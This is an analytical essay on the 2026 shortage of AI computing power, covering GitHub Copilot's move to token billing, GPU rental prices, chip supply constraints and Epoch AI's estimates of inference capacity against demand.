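GitHub's Copilot offers models from several companies, including Anthropic's Opus. Until June, GitHub charged for most use of these models by the "premium request". A quick question and a coding session of several hours could each count as one request and cost the user the same, and GitHub absorbed much of the extra cost of long sessions.

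GitHub announced two kinds of limit on 10 April. One protected the service as a whole, and users who reached it had to wait for the session to reset. The other applied to a single model or family of models, and users who reached it could switch to a different one. GitHub's *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (2026) attributed the strain on its shared infrastructure to "high concurrency and intense usage", meaning that users ran many requests at once, and asked them to spread out their work.

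The same day, GitHub stopped offering free trials of Copilot Pro. GitHub (2026) gave a different reason for this, a sharp rise in abuse of the trials. The abuse meant that some of the load on Copilot came from people who were never going to pay. On 13 April, GitHub also ended the trials already under way (GitHub, 2026).

On 20 April GitHub stopped taking new subscribers for the Student, Pro and Pro+ plans. The free plan stayed open, and existing subscribers could still move between plans. GitHub also removed Opus from the $10 Pro plan but kept it in the $39 Pro+ plan. Subscribers could cancel and claim a refund until 20 May. Two days later, GitHub extended the halt to smaller organisations that bought Copilot Business online, though existing customers could still add employees (GitHub, 2026).

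GitHub was clearer than Anthropic about what each limit was for. Its session limits were mainly meant to prevent overload at peak times. GitHub said it had added weekly limits because long tasks running in parallel led to "prohibitively high costs", so these limits made up for a price that was too low at any hour.

Copilot may have been short of capacity partly because Anthropic was. GitHub singled out Opus models for removal, and one of its two new limits depended on the capacity available for each model. But Opus is also expensive, so cost alone could explain why GitHub chose to remove those models.

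### How Copilot is billed now

Since 1 June, GitHub has charged for Copilot by the token. Plan prices stayed the same, at $10 a month for Pro and $39 for Pro+, and each plan now includes credits worth that amount. GitHub deducts usage from these credits at published API rates. Suggestions that complete a line of code as the user types remain free. Users who run out of credits can no longer switch to a cheaper model without paying.

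At the Opus prices used earlier for Claude's subscriptions, $39 buys about 90 coding tasks (four each working day) if caching works and about 20 if it doesn't. Copilot subscribers now get only as many tokens as their plan's price would buy, while Claude subscribers can get more.

GitHub gave existing company customers extra credits for June, July and August. Business customers received $30 of credits per employee for their $19, and Enterprise customers received $70 for their $39. When those offers ended, the included credits fell by 37 per cent for Business customers and 44 per cent for Enterprise customers. People who had paid for a year in advance kept their old request allowances until their plans ran out, but GitHub raised the number of requests that each model used up.

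GitHub kept individual sign-ups closed when the new billing began, but introduced a larger plan, Max, for existing subscribers (GitHub, 2026). Sign-ups began to reopen on 17 June, eight weeks after the halt, according to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026). Business and Enterprise customers who pay by card or PayPal had to wait until 3 September, according to the news site AInauten, citing GitHub's announcement. New seats on those plans have required payment in advance since 1 September, so GitHub may have kept these sign-ups closed longer because it was worried about unpaid bills.

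Anthropic credited new chips when it relaxed its limits in May. GitHub reopened after changing its prices, and had said from the start that the halt was meant to keep the service reliable while it prepared the new billing. This order of events suggests that GitHub's main problem was the cost of heavy users. A chip shortage is still possible, because people use fewer tokens when they pay for each one, which would also ease a shortage.

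### Who pays for each kind of rationing

The companies' methods put the burden on different people and free very different amounts of compute.

| Method | Main example | Who bears the cost | Compute it frees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a product | Sora | The product's users and partners | Everything the product used |
| Refusing new customers | Copilot, April to June | People who wanted to join | None already in use |
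| Charging by the token | Copilot since June | Heavy users | Whatever they decide not to buy |
| Limits by hour | Claude, March to May | People who work at busy times | Chips at the peak, but little in total |

On the invented plan, 90 light users cost $5 a month each and ten heavy users cost $200 each, so the heavy users account for $2,000 of the $2,450 total. If paying by the token made the heavy users halve their use, the plan would need 41 per cent less compute.

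Refusing new customers has a much weaker effect. If the plan was growing by 10 per cent a month, a two-month halt prevents a rise of 21 per cent but frees none of the capacity that existing users already take. A 25 per cent rise in use by the ten heavy users would add $500 and cancel nearly all of the benefit. GitHub's situation was similar, since it reported that use was intensifying among all its users. The halt could give GitHub time to introduce a new price system but couldn't replace one.

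Limits on use at certain hours, such as Anthropic's peak-hour rule, help only if the shortage is confined to those hours. They also fall hardest on people who can't choose when they work, such as someone with a noon deadline, who may value an hour of Claude more than a hobbyist does outside peak hours.

Charging by the token handles that case better, because the person with the deadline can pay to continue. But it makes bills unpredictable and drives away users who had chosen a subscription to avoid that. Windsurf, another maker of coding tools, instead replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas in March and sold extra use at API prices, according to The Decoder.

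The fastest way for a company to free chips is to close a product it can spare. OpenAI had such a product in Sora, but Anthropic sold little besides access to Claude.

### Why ChatGPT failed less often than Claude

Ookla's count of disruption days overstates how much worse Claude did in the spring, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's own uptime figures for September also favour OpenAI. Neither company reached 99.99 per cent uptime, which The Decoder gives as the usual standard for established cloud providers. That standard allows only 13 minutes of downtime in 90 days.

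The most likely reason for ChatGPT's better record is that it was growing slowly. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October and more than 900 million at the end of March, an increase of about an eighth in six months. Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled in less than four months. OpenAI had also already built login systems and databases for hundreds of millions of people, while Anthropic was rebuilding its own as the traffic arrived.

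OpenAI also had more room for error. It spread its work over five cloud companies (Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google), partly for reliability. If it had ordered chips for the billion ChatGPT users it expected by the end of 2025, some of those chips would have been free for Codex. It could also take on customers who left Anthropic. One was Retool, whose founder, David Hsu, told the Wall Street Journal that he still preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

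OpenAI's experience suggests that a lack of chips was not enough on its own to cause Claude's outages. OpenAI was also short of compute, according to Friar, but it dropped projects and kept ChatGPT running. A company that sees a shortage coming can usually choose which users lose access, by closing a product or tightening a limit. Outages become likely when demand grows faster than the company makes those cuts.

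## Whether the world was short of AI computing power

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all cut back between late March and late April 2026. Either the whole industry was short of chips, or each of the three companies had misjudged its own needs. Rental prices help to show which, because a company that has ordered too few chips can normally rent from one with a surplus, and prices rise steeply only when few owners have spare chips.

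### Rents and terms in spring 2026

The Economist reported that by late April, renting an H100, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022, cost about 30 per cent more than in November. Customers who couldn't get newer chips were bidding for the H100 instead, when it should have become cheaper as faster chips replaced it. Rents for Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, rose faster. The Decoder reported that an hour on a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 in April, up 48 per cent from $2.75 two months earlier, according to an index by Ornn, a GPU rental platform.

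Sellers also set harder terms. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, raised its prices by more than 20 per cent towards the end of 2025 and began to require smaller customers to sign three-year contracts instead of one-year ones. Amazon had nearly sold out of its Trainium2 chips, and customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, which was not due until 2027. Tunguz expected start-ups to suffer most, since sellers would favour their most profitable customers. A start-up that needed chips for six months might not have found a seller at any reasonable price.

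Complaints from executives, several of which Tunguz collected, are weaker evidence, partly because they are old. Sam Altman said in February 2025 that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", and a month later Safra Catz, then head of Oracle, said her company was turning customers away or making them wait. Sellers can also benefit from telling customers that their product is scarce.

Rents are prices that customers actually paid, but they cover only a small part of the market, since most chips are used by their owners or committed under long contracts. Suppose the world has 100 chips, of which 95 are committed and five are rented by the hour. If companies suddenly need two more, total demand rises by only 2 per cent, but customers now want to rent seven chips when only five are available, so the rent rises until they want only five. A 48 per cent jump in rents therefore shows that spare chips were scarce,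 but not that the world's shortfall was large.

### Why hardware suppliers held back

The Economist compared what companies planned to invest in 2026 with what they had invested in 2024. The five largest cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) planned to invest $677 billion, up 190 per cent from $234 billion. About 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment planned to invest $223 billion, up 45 per cent from $153 billion. These suppliers planned to add 16 cents of investment for every extra dollar the cloud companies planned to spend.

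The gap between suppliers' investment and their customers' spending is too wide for supply to have kept up easily. Suppliers can invest less than their customers spend, because a factory makes chips for many years and some of the cloud companies' money goes to Nvidia's profits rather than to more hardware. But TSMC's most advanced factories were already at full capacity, and its investment had fallen as a share of sales, from about half in 2022 to a third.

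Chipmakers have good reason to be careful about expanding, because they sell additions to the world's stock of chips, and additions can fall while the stock is still growing. Suppose the cloud companies own 100 chips and want 340 a year later, so they buy 240. If they want 50 per cent more the year after that, they buy only 170, and the chipmaker's sales drop by 29 per cent. If the chipmaker had started building a new factory two or three years earlier to sell more than 240 chips a year, that factory would now be partly idle.

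A customer can remove some of that risk by paying for the factory. Nvidia was doing this by the autumn, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). The company committed billions of dollars to six suppliers that package and test chips or make parts for them, in return for reserved capacity that arrives in 2027 and 2028. Elon Musk's more ambitious plan, a giant chip plant he calls the Terafab, is unlikely to produce anything before 2028.

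### Memory, processors, power and sites

AI chips need fast memory beside them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three big producers of this high-bandwidth memory, had sold most of their 2026 supply by April, and The Economist reported that demand was expected to exceed supply for at least three more years. In March Google published TurboQuant, a method for running AI with less memory. Memory-makers' shares fell briefly, but the method did not change that forecast.

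The shortage also reached CPUs, the ordinary processors that coordinate an agent's work between calls to the model. Morgan Stanley estimated that agent systems need one CPU for every GPU, whereas chatbots need one for every 12. By July, Chinese cloud companies had to make long-term commitments to get server CPUs, according to *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026). Login systems and databases also run on CPUs, so the shortage could have made it harder to repair these parts of a service, which can fail even when there are enough GPUs.

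Chips also need a building with electricity. In October 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Six months later Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, told The Economist that there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. Both can be right, because the scarcest part limits how much computing the world can run, and which part is scarcest can change.

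Local opposition to data centres probably matters more for later years than it did for April 2026. By one count, it blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. Maine's legislature voted in April to ban large data centres until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. *Air pollution from data center power projects is a rising concern* (Rives, 2026) reports that people in Ohio and Pennsylvania now also oppose the gas plants that companies are building to avoid waiting for a grid connection. 451 Research estimates that the GPU servers due to ship by the end of 2030 will need over 60 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity, 12 times the maximum Anthropic can get under its agreement with Amazon.

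### Rents and supply in late 2026

Chip rents kept rising for most of the year. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia indicated on an earnings call in late August that the following year's supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the rent of a B200, a Blackwell chip, had risen 48 per cent since late August.

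AI chip rental prices began to fall in the autumn. Rents for the B300, a faster Blackwell chip, fell 24 per cent from their mid-October peak, and those for the older H200 fell 16 per cent. SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 per cent, to roughly what big customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate.

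The table combines several kinds of price measure. The H100 figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the latest B200 and B300 figures come from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Dollars per GPU-hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Blackwell | 2.75 | Ornn index | The Decoder |
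| April | Blackwell | 4.08 | Ornn index | The Decoder |
| Mid-October | H100 | 2.74 | Actual deals | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October | H100 | 3.53 | Median advertised price | EconoTimes |
| Late November | H200 | 6.53 | Market rate | Parekh |
| Late November | Blackwell, small groups | 10 to 12 | SpaceX's asking price | Parekh |
| 28 November | B200 | 9.52 | Implied price | EconoTimes |
| 28 November | B300 | 10.85 | Implied price | EconoTimes |

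These figures don't form one series. In the same week of October, the advertised price of an H100 was 29 per cent higher than the price in actual deals. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so a rent 2.4 times as high suggests a different kind of deal as well as a better chip. S&P Global, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, began publishing 16 daily prices for Nvidia chips on 1 December to give buyers a common measure, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026).

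Even so, in late November, after several weeks of falling rents, a B200 seems to have cost about twice as much to rent as a Blackwell chip had in April. If rents are taken as evidence of a shortage in April, they also imply a worse one in the autumn, when Anthropic had already loosened its limits. By then Anthropic was paying for extra chips under its deals with SpaceX and others.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" at the end of November. Chip rents on multi-year contracts had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, according to 财联社's summary of the report, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The report gave two main causes. First, a new American export rule had left extra chips in the United States. Parekh explains that the rule stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East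 Asian data centres. Second, more expensive loans and delays in building data centres had reduced AI companies' demand.

Delays in building data centres can leave servers unsold while computing power remains scarce, as Nadella found in 2025. The difference between long and short contracts also suggests that the market was reacting mostly to expectations about later years. The hourly rent of a B200 fell by only 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November. A three-year contract signed in November 2026 mostly covers 2027 to 2029, and JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

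Musk said that prices were falling for groups of up to about 5,000 GPUs but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He sells both, so he has an interest in playing down the fall. If he is right, the shortage has eased most for inference, which can run on a single rack of chips, whereas training a large model needs thousands of chips working closely together.

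### Epoch AI's model of one rack

In May 2026 Epoch AI tried to calculate how much work the existing chips could do. Rents don't measure this, only how badly companies want more chips. Epoch AI imagined that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 were running a single model, Kimi K2.6. These Blackwell-generation chips had about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 was then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's own index.

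The chips sit in racks of 72 that work as one machine. In Epoch AI's basic case, B users share a GB200 rack at once, and each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. The rack first processes the prompt and then generates the answer.

When it reads the prompt, the model can process all 8,000 tokens together. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition. The prompt therefore takes

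8,000 × 32 billion × 2 = 512 trillion operations.

A GB200 rack can in theory perform 720 quadrillion operations a second at the precision Epoch AI assumed, so this takes 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step that compares the tokens with one another, brings the time to about 1 millisecond per user, or B milliseconds for B users. Once the rack has more than a few users, moving the data takes far less time than the computation, so computing speed limits this stage.

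Writing is different because the model produces one token at a time, and the rack has to fetch the whole model from memory for each one. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so one fetch takes 0.868 milliseconds and 1,000 fetches take 868 milliseconds. Each fetch serves all the users at once. Over 1,000 tokens, each user adds about half a millisecond for fetching the stored form of their own text and another half for computation. Computation takes much less time in total than fetching, so memory speed limits the writing stage.

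While the memory is busy with one group's answers, the processors can start reading the next group's prompts. A full cycle then takes as long as whichever part of the hardware has more to do:

cycle time = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds.

The expression 1.5B covers all the computation, B for reading and 0.5B for writing. The other expression, 869 + 0.5B, covers all the memory traffic, including just under a millisecond for the reading stage. The two are equal when B = 869. Each cycle produces 1,000 tokens per user, so the rack's output per second is 1,000 × B divided by the cycle time in seconds.

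| Users at once | Computation (ms) | Memory (ms) | Rack's output (tokens a second) | Output per user (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 600 | 1,069 | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 1,738 | 2,607 | 1,738 | 667,000 | 384 |

Below 869 users, an extra user adds almost no time, because the rack has to read the model from memory anyway. Above that number, the rack's total output stops growing, so more users slow everyone's answers. A provider with too few chips can therefore keep accepting requests for a while by making all of them slower.

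Epoch AI's fuller calculation also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. Epoch AI gives the resulting ceiling for the rack as 610,000 tokens a second in one place and 640,000 in another. Its figure for the computation needed for writing is also inconsistent, at 0.3 milliseconds per user at first and 0.5 in the final sum. Using 0.3 would raise the simple estimate of the ceiling, 667,000 tokens a second, by about 15 per cent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

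Real hardware never reaches its rated speed. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of a closely related model, Kimi K2.5. The predictions fitted best with the chips running at 65 per cent of their rated computing speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These adjustments lowered the rack's estimated output to 400,000 tokens a second. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the lower computing speed, which is what limits a busy rack.

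The correction is less reliable than it looks. Before the correction, the model overestimated the test results fivefold on average. The error was smaller in the busiest tests, but even those ran on much less hardware than a full rack, so Epoch AI had to extrapolate to get its figure of 400,000.

### From one rack to the world

Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks, which would produce 10.8 billion tokens a second at 400,000 each. The 21,000 GB300 racks compute one and a half times as fast and would add about 12.6 billion. Epoch AI rounds the total for these short requests to 20 billion output tokens a second. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which are more typical of a long coding session, its total is only 500 million.

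| Input and output per request | Output (billions a second) | Input read (billions a second) | Total (billions a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 | 160 | 180 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 | 150 | 156 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 | 64 | 64.5 |

Output falls 40-fold from the top row to the bottom, mainly because the chips have to process 16 times as much input for each answer. That alone would cut output to about a sixteenth, or 1.25 billion tokens a second. Attention accounts for the remaining drop to 500 million. The model compares each token with the ones before it, so a prompt 16 times as long needs about 256 times as many comparisons. The total number of tokens processed per second, counting both input and output, falls less than threefold.

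Epoch AI's figure for long requests is probably too low for agents, because it assumes that the chips process the whole input of each request from scratch. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, about 93 per cent of the coding agents' input came from a cache. If the same were true of a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the chips would process only about 9,000 new ones. They would still have to compare the new tokens with all the old ones and hold the cached input in memory, but they could serve several times as many requests as Epoch AI's figure implies.

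### How many tokens people wanted

Google, probably the largest producer of tokens, has reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, very likely counting both input and output. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. By Epoch AI's figures, the Blackwell chips alone could have processed about 35 times that total if all requests were short, and 12 times if all were long.

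Two of the simplifications behind these ratios roughly cancel out. The estimate leaves out the 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power that was not in these chips. It also assumes that the chips only serve customers, but Heim estimated that about 60 per cent of computing power goes to research. If that share held everywhere, the computing power left for customers across all the world's AI chips would have roughly equalled the total computing power of the Blackwell chips that Epoch AI counted.

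The choice of which model to assume matters more. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest model that spring, cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guessed that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, sold close to cost. On that guess, a GPT-5.5 token cost 3.75 times as much to produce as a Kimi K2.6 token. But many of Google's tokens are short search summaries that probably come from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6.

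Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from software engineers, the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per employee per day if they had 25 tokens of input for each token of output. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. The world has about 30 million software engineers. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 47 per cent of developers used AI daily, which would be 14.1 million engineers worldwide. The table applies the heavy users' figures to all of them.

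| Use by each engineer | Output tokens a day | Worldwide output a second |
|---|---|---|
| Average at Meta | 1 million | 160 million |
| Apple's limit, spent on Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 million | 820 million |
| Apple's limit, spent on Kimi K2.6 | 25 million | 4.1 billion |

Epoch AI rounds the range to between 200 million and 4 billion. The top of that range is far above any demand that existed in May. It assumes that every engineer who uses AI daily spends the maximum that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend. Over 250 working days, that would cost more than $1 trillion a year, about 15 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter.

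Even the bottom of the range is too high to describe current use. At 25 input tokens for each output token, it comes to more than 4 billion tokens a second in total, or most of what Exponential View counted worldwide. Meta's employees evidently use far more AI than a typical engineer does, but their use may still be a fair guide to what other companies will want in a year or two.

Epoch AI concluded that at the longest prompts the Blackwell chips "would struggle to serve all this potential demand". But it calculated that demand using prompts of 25,000 tokens. If Meta's 60 trillion tokens had come from requests with 128,000 tokens of input, each employee would have received about 180,000 output tokens a day, not 1 million. Demand from all the engineers would then be 30 million tokens a second, well within the 500 million available. The conclusion holds only if engineers want as many answers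 when each one requires the model to read five times as much, which could happen as agents take on longer tasks.

### Supply grows more slowly than demand

Epoch AI's case for a coming crunch rests mostly on demand growing faster than supply. The world's AI computing speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and its memory speed 4.1-fold, so Epoch AI used the lower figure for the growth of inference capacity. Google's token count and Exponential View's total were both growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold every year (10 ÷ 3.4), and even a large surplus disappears quickly.

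The next table reduces the ratios above in two steps. The first step is to assume that every request goes to a model as costly as GPT-5.5. The second is to assume also that the busiest hour needs 1.6 times the average number of chips, as in the hypothetical service used earlier to explain Anthropic's peak-hour rule.

| | All requests short | All requests long |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity ÷ tokens in use | 35 | 12.5 |
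| With a model as costly as GPT-5.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| At the busiest hour | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Time until the surplus is gone | 20 months | 8 months |

If we count from the start of 2026, the surplus would run out between September 2026 and August 2027. These inputs are too rough for a forecast, and the column for long requests ignores caching. But by this arithmetic, the world as a whole could still have served its customers in April 2026.

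Supply may be growing more slowly than 3.4-fold. JPMorgan estimated that AI chip shipments would rise by 61 per cent in 2026, from 10.1 million to 16.3 million. For the computing power of each year's shipments to grow 3.4-fold, the average chip would have to become 2.1 times as fast in a year, but a GB300 is only 1.5 times as fast as a GB200. If the average chip became only 1.5 times as fast, the world's total computing power would grow about 2.7-fold and the surplus would run out sooner.

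The demand side of the argument is even weaker, because the computing needed per token varies. If the average falls by 66 per cent a year, tenfold growth in tokens requires only 3.4 times as much computing, and supply keeps pace. A move to smaller models could produce a fall of that size. OpenRouter's average price per token fell even faster in 2026, though its customers still spent far more in total.

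Epoch AI acknowledges that its analysis leaves out efficiency improvements. These free chips by letting small models replace large ones, but they also create new demand. Epoch AI also doesn't know whether small or large models account for most of the growth.

Epoch AI expected a crunch to raise the price of tokens from large models and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Anthropic's current plans fit the second prediction, since they reserve most use of Fable for higher-paying subscribers. The predicted price rise has not happened so far. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent between late August and late November, while the cost of renting a B200 rose 48 per cent. To keep the same margin, a provider that rented its chips by the hour would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip (1.48 ÷ 0.51). Better software may have supplied part of that increase.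 The rest would have come out of profits or, if the 49 per cent is an average over everything Anthropic sells, from customers moving to cheaper models.

### How one company can run short

A worldwide average assumes that any chip can serve any customer, but each company has only the chips it ordered a year or more earlier. Suppose the world has 200 chips and needs 180. One company has 60 and needs 100, while the others have 140 and need 80. The first company has to turn away two-fifths of its customers, although the world has 20 more chips than it needs. The others have 60 spare chips, more than enough to cover the first company's shortage of 40, if they are willing to rent them out.

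Spare chips may not be available to a company that runs short. The companies with the most chips sell rival models, and they can use their chips for research when customer demand is low. Much of the remaining capacity is committed under contracts that last for years. Buying new chips takes time, and who gets them first doesn't depend on money alone. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, closely monitors how the company divides them among its cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*.

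Rented chips also have to suit the work. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 partly because it ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres. Those problems matter much more for training one model across several sites than for answering customers' requests, which each rack can handle on its own. The 220,000 GPUs were therefore worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, but they did not help Claude's subscribers until the two companies signed their agreement in May.
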